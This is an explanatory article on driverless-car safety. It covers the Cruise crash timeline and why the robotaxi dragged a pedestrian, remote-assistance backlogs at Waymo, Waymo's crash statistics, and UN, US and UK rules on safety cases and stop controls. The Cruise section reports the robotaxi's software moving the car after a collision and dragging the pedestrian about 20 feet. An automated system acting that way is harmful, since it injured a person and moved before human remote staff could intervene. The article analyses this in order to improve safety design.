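Network delay is one reason remote staff can't take over emergency braking. In the earlier example of the hidden child, the car has a little under 0.9 seconds to start braking. If the video takes 0.15 seconds to reach the operator and the brake command takes 0.1 seconds to return, network delay alone uses up more than a quarter of that time.

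The operator's own response would take much longer. In urgent takeover experiments, even drivers sitting in the car needed 2.25 seconds on average, and this car would reach the child in 1.6 seconds, so a perfect connection would not be enough. The operator would also have to be watching that car at that moment, and Koopman notes that Cruise had no continuous remote supervision.

### The Cruise crash

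On the night of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco was crossing a street against the signal when a Nissan hit her and threw her in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her, stopped, and then dragged her while trying to pull over. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to investigate, and published Exponent's report with some sections blacked out.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
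|---|---|
| −5.3 | The pedestrian left the robotaxi's lane and entered the Nissan's |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 | She landed in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sent commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stopped |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over with her underneath |
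| 5.8 | The software detected wheel slip and began another stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi came to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian if the software had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before the impact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have had no time to react. But it had already predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. It checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they would hit each other.

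When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was about 23 metres from where it later hit her. It was travelling at 28 km/h and could have stopped in roughly 6 metres, including brake delay. These figures are hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision.

Exponent also concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, because drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. That is probably right for most drivers, but one who braked after 2 seconds would have had about 7 metres left and needed about 5 to stop.

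Koopman also criticises how the robotaxi behaved before the Nissan hit the pedestrian. While she was crossing its lane, the robotaxi accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. The prediction was correct, but the higher speed left less time to react when she came back into the lane.

### Why the robotaxi moved again

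The worst mistake came after the robotaxi had stopped. Cruise's software based its response to a collision on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact was. The software had stopped recognising the woman as a pedestrian, but this made no difference because it treated anything other than a motor vehicle or a similarly large object as a person. Its response therefore depended on the location of the impact. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop, but after a side collision the car was supposed to stop in the outermost lane.

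The software located the impact using the object positions it had tracked just before the collision. The pedestrian was so close that the car's lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the frontal collision as a side impact.

The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it could still have stayed where it was. But its map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software rejected the stopping position. The car would probably have stayed still if either the impact location or the map had been correct.

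Her legs remained visible in a side camera as the car dragged her, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because its wheels were turning at different speeds, and Koopman reports that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash.

The software didn't need to locate the impact correctly to choose the safer action. Let *p* be the probability that somebody is under the car or trapped against it. Moving has an expected cost of *p* × C_drag, where C_drag is the harm of dragging a person, and staying still costs C_block, the harm of blocking the lane. The car should stay still when

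*p* > C_block / C_drag.

If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stay still whenever *p*, the probability that someone is under it, is above 0.1%. The car had just hit something that its software treated as a person, so *p* was far higher than that. A person can end up under a wheel after a side impact too.

The robotaxi paused for only 0.05 seconds before it moved again. Remote staff connected to it within 5 seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote assistance after a collision. Even ten seconds would have given the staff a chance to intervene, with almost no effect on traffic.

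Cruise may have had a reason to avoid blocking the road. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier incidents, in which stranded robotaxis held up traffic in San Francisco, could have influenced the design. A company that focuses on reducing stops can make its cars too ready to move.

Cruise kept its other cars running after the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days later, saying that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. In effect, the regulator switched the system off for the whole fleet. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles.

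### When many cars need help at once

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 disabled traffic lights across much of the city. Some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at intersections and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo said afterwards that its software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes sends remote staff a request for confirmation. Its cars went through more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

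Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 20 remote staff, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. If each car needs help once an hour, about eight staff are busy at any time. In a power cut, each car might need help after every five minutes of driving. The staff can answer only 40 requests a minute, so each car gets one answer every 25 minutes and is stationary for 20 of them.

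A company that plans for the average number of requests will therefore have too few staff when one event affects the whole fleet. Extra staff would help, but it would take about 100 to answer this many requests without a growing backlog. A power cut can also disrupt the mobile network, and then extra staff may not be able to connect to the cars.

Waymo said it would give its software information about power cuts so that the cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. That should reduce the backlog, but it also means remote staff will check fewer of the software's decisions.

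### How often driverless cars crash

The best evidence on driverless crashes comes from Waymo. In its latest analysis, Waymo reports that its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The analysis compares those cars with human drivers in the same cities and counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo also took part in a smaller peer-reviewed study, published by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The table's results for that study come from Waymo's summary.

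The third comparison uses insurance claims, which don't depend on whether anyone called the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results.

| Comparison | Miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's latest analysis | Over 270 million | 82% for crashes with an injury, 95% for serious injury or death |
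| Peer-reviewed study | 56.7 million | 92% for crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% for cyclists, 96% for injury crashes at intersections |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% for property damage claims, 92% for bodily injury claims |

Waymo says the 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes. Human drivers would therefore have had about 1,026 over the same distance, while Waymo's cars had about 185. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

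The estimate for serious injuries is less precise. Up to March 2026, Waymo reported 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or about three instead of 50. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. The data are still too limited to estimate the effect on deaths, since the average American rate would imply only about three in 270 million miles.

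Waymo's cars are new, while many people drive old cars without AEB, so the insurance study also compared Waymo's cars with recent human-driven models. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury.

Waymo or its partners produced all three comparisons. The human benchmark on Waymo's safety page covers only surface streets, so it is of little use for judging safety on motorways. Researchers outside the company can check the crash reports that operators must file with NHTSA, but these don't include the distance driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses reports from every company that files them, but without distances it can compare only the types of crashes, not how often they happen.

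The results also cover only Waymo's cars, operating with help from remote staff. They are strong evidence that Waymo's service has fewer injury crashes than human drivers do, but they don't show that another company's robotaxis would do as well. They also don't measure other harm, such as delays to an ambulance behind a stationary robotaxi.

### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for driverless cars, in two versions to suit different legal systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as those in the EU. A parallel Global Technical Regulation also covers countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

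UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules would take effect in about a month. But governments normally have six months to object to new regulations under the treaty behind No. 185, so that version is more likely to take effect in early 2027.

A manufacturer must submit a safety case arguing that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk in the conditions it is designed for. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, and must record safety data and report serious incidents after the cars go on sale. The driving system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver.

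According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft set no numerical performance requirements, but it required the system to try to reduce the severity of a collision it can't avoid. The Uber test car, which braked hard only if that would prevent a collision, would have had trouble meeting this requirement.

Without numerical limits, the rules are more flexible but harder to enforce. In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) asked how anyone would measure whether a system matches a competent and careful driver. It warned that, without independent assessment, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise". It also wanted incident reports to include whether the car had tried to reach a minimal risk condition, whether remote staff were involved and how many miles the fleet had driven.

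In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE notes that the UN text requires manufacturers to report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it stops successfully in an unsafe place. The text doesn't define an unsafe place either. A robotaxi that stops across the exit of a fire station could therefore count as a successful stop and go unreported, unless another reporting rule applies.

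### The United States and Britain

The UN rules don't automatically change American law, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt their text. The country has no federal standard for how well a driverless car must drive. NHTSA had proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which companies would report and publish more safety information and might receive exemptions from existing vehicle standards in return. An independent assessor would have examined their designs.

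NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the agency expected few companies to take part because industry groups considered the reporting too burdensome. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, had wanted the programme to be mandatory. That would have solved low participation, but companies would have opposed it even more strongly.

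Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, with small pilot schemes for driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

The Act requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems. The Act largely follows the Law Commissions' 2022 report, which recommended requiring a safety case, but it leaves the detailed evidence requirements to regulations. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold certain safety information, which was one of the main complaints against Cruise.

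### Who should be able to stop the car?

On the day it withdrew AV STEP, NHTSA proposed changing FMVSS 135, the American brake standard, which requires a foot pedal and a manual parking brake control. The proposal would drop both requirements for vehicles without driving controls, but these vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances as other cars. The public comment period closed on 26 August, after NHTSA (2026) extended it by 30 days.

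Systems on board would have to operate the brakes, so a manufacturer could not rely on commands from outside the car. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that NHTSA takes no position for now on how a passenger should be able to tell a driverless car to stop, or on how the car should respond.

The case for a stop button is that passengers sometimes know things the software doesn't. A passenger might smell smoke or see someone's coat caught in the door. Passengers would probably be too slow to prevent a crash, but most would notice that the car had just run someone over. Koopman argues that a safety supervisor on board could have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. A passenger with a button might have done the same, without needing a network connection.

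But stopping the car can cause harm. A passenger who panics, or a child who plays with the button, could leave the car stopped in a fast lane. Crowell & Moring note that passengers could press a brake pedal by accident or on purpose and interfere with the driving system. If the car had a stop control on the outside, an attacker could use it to trap the people inside.

These objections are much stronger for a moving car than for a stationary one. At motorway speed, a button could signal the software to stop at the next safe place, which would prevent most accidental stops in fast lanes. If the car has already stopped, the same button could keep it from moving. That would usually cause a delay at worst, although passengers would need a way to release the car if it had stopped on a railway crossing.

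Emergency crews also need a way to keep the car still. Firefighters reached the Cruise robotaxi about eight minutes after the crash, with the pedestrian still trapped underneath, and had to ask remote staff in Arizona to keep the car from moving. A physical control would have worked even if the connection had failed.

Fire crews sometimes need to move a car that is blocking their engine. If the car has a steering wheel and pedals, a firefighter may be able to drive it away. Without them, the crew would need another way to move it at low speed, or have to wait for remote staff or a tow truck. The brake proposal leaves that problem to manufacturers. NHTSA says it will deal with passengers' requests to stop through its powers over safety defects for now, and later through performance standards for automated driving.
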